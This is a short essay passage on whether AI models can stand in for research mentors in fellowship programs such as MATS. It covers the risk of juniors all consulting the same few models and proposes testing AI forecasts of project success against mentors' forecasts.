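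One danger is that beginners everywhere would consult the same few AI models. Human mentors disagree, so a student who asks several can find out which views are controversial. If a popular model's advice were consistently biased against one line of research, hundreds of juniors might drop it at once, and few would find out that the advice was wrong.

AI is also a poor substitute for a mentor's contacts, and a chatbot can't write a reference that employers trust. So AI will probably change what mentors do before it makes them unnecessary. A fellow who gets two hours a week with a mentor could take coding problems to an agent and spend that time discussing which question to ask and whether the last result is believable.

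Fellowships are well placed to find out how much of the rest AI can do. Before each project starts, a program could ask the mentor, another researcher in the same area and an AI model to estimate the project's chance of success, then compare the estimates with the results a year later. A program as large as MATS could learn fairly quickly whether the model's forecasts were much worse than the mentors'. It would take longer to learn whether fellows who relied on the model became good judges themselves.
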